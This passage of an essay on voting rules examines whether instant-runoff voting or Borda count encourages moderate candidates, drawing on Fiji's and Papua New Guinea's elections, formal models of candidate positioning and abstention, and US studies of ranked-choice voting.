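The majority moderates would beat every other party head to head, and they win under Borda. IRV eliminates the minority hardliners first, which raises the minority moderates to 40. The majority moderates are then last, so they are eliminated and their votes pass to the majority hardliners, who win by 60 to 40 without any support from the minority.

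The majority moderates could still win through Horowitz's mechanism. If eight of the 18 minority hardliners ranked them second, they would have 33 votes after the first elimination and the minority moderates 32. The majority moderates would then survive and win by 65 to 35. Seeking second preferences works here only because those votes transfer before the majority moderates are eliminated.

Fiji adopted IRV in its 1997 constitution to encourage cooperation between indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians. In the 1999 election, the mainly Indo-Fijian Labour Party won 37 of the 71 seats and formed a government with indigenous Fijian parties. Transfers across ethnic lines contributed to this result, which gives some support to Horowitz's view. But Labour had exchanged preferences with parties that included Fijian hardliners, to defeat the two more conciliatory parties that had negotiated the constitution.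 One of these, the National Federation Party, won no seats despite getting about a third of the Indo-Fijian vote. Labour therefore gained transfers more through a deal between parties than through moderate policies.

A coup removed Fiji's government in 2000. By the 2006 election, one mainly indigenous Fijian party and one mainly Indo-Fijian party held nearly all the seats, and another coup followed that December. Fiji later replaced IRV with proportional representation. The coups had causes other than the voting rule, but this record gives little support to the claim that IRV produces moderation.

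Fiji was also a poor test of Horowitz's theory. In 46 of the 71 seats, only voters from one ethnic category could vote, so candidates had no other group's preferences to seek. Most voters also ticked a box accepting their party's list of preferences instead of ranking the candidates themselves, so party leaders could exchange votes without persuading the other group's voters that they had become more moderate.

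Papua New Guinea used IRV in 1964, 1968 and 1972, before independence from Australia. It then used plurality from 1977 until 2002. Since 2007, its general elections have used a version of IRV in which voters rank three candidates. Reilly argues that candidates in the early elections campaigned outside their own clans and formed alliances to win second preferences, and that plurality removed the reason to do this. Under plurality, more candidates stood, many winners had less than a fifth of the vote, and election violence grew.

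Comparing these periods can't isolate the effect of the rule, because independence made a seat in parliament more valuable and politics changed in many other ways between 1972 and 1977. Papua New Guinea also has hundreds of small language groups and clans, none of which can win many seats alone. That makes alliances more useful to them than they would be to a party representing half of a polarised electorate.

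*When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?* is more favourable to Horowitz's view. It simulates candidates in ethnically divided societies who adjust their positions to maximise their votes, and finds that IRV can reduce ideological polarisation among candidates more than plurality does. In the simulations, IRV can also reduce ethnic polarisation among voters, especially when candidates try to maximise their first, second and third choices together. But a candidate who pursues all three treats lower preferences as valuable in themselves, which fits Borda better than IRV, because an IRV candidate needs enough first preferences to avoid elimination before receiving transfers.

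### When voters might stay at home

Most of these models assume that everyone votes. Buisseret and Prato instead let people abstain if they don't like any candidate enough, which gives candidates a reason to please their most loyal supporters. In their model, A and B compete for a majority of the electorate, while C has a fixed position and the support of a large minority. A and B each choose whether to appeal to their core supporters or to the moderates between them, and A has at least as many core supporters as B.

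Under plurality, A and B both have to beat C, and each appeals to moderates if they outnumber the candidate's own core supporters. Under IRV, A can beat C with the help of B's transfers, so A's main task may be to stay ahead of B in the first round. Mobilising the core may be the best way to do this if A has a much larger core than B, core supporters are strongly attached to their candidate and many people are likely to abstain. A may then take a more extreme position under IRV than under plurality.

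B always has a stronger reason to moderate under IRV, because B needs both first preferences from moderates and second preferences from A's supporters. IRV can therefore push two candidates in the same election in opposite directions. Buisseret and Prato also find that IRV may raise or lower turnout, so its advocates can't rely on higher turnout to offset A's incentive.

Evidence from the United States doesn't yet show which effect is larger. Drutman and Strano (2022), in *Evaluating the Effects of Ranked-Choice Voting*, introduce 15 papers on electoral reform, most of which find that replacing plurality with IRV has little effect or a small positive one. Of the two that considered whether IRV favours moderate or extreme candidates, one found that it helped moderates and the other found no difference.

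### Candidates under Borda

There is almost no comparable evidence for Borda. Barbaro works out which kinds of candidate win under different voting rules, not how candidates respond to those rules, although he presents the comparison as a study of their incentives. *Would letting people vote for multiple candidates yield policy moderation?* (Dellis, 2009) models candidates' decisions about whether to run under rules that use full rankings, but it is also theoretical. The laboratory experiments described earlier fixed the options and studied only the voters.

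The elections in Slovenia and Nauru don't provide the missing evidence, for the reasons given earlier. Politicians in Kiribati's parliament responded to the rule by coordinating their rankings rather than by moving towards the centre.

Insincere voting could also weaken Borda's pull towards the median. Myerson points out that a rational voter gives the most points to the serious contender they prefer and the fewest to the one they dislike, and puts candidates with no chance in between. A candidate who moves to the centre and becomes a serious contender may therefore be ranked last by supporters of both wings. Cox's cutoff assumes that those voters would rank the candidate sincerely, and no one has observed enough Borda elections to know whether candidates would expect sincere rankings.
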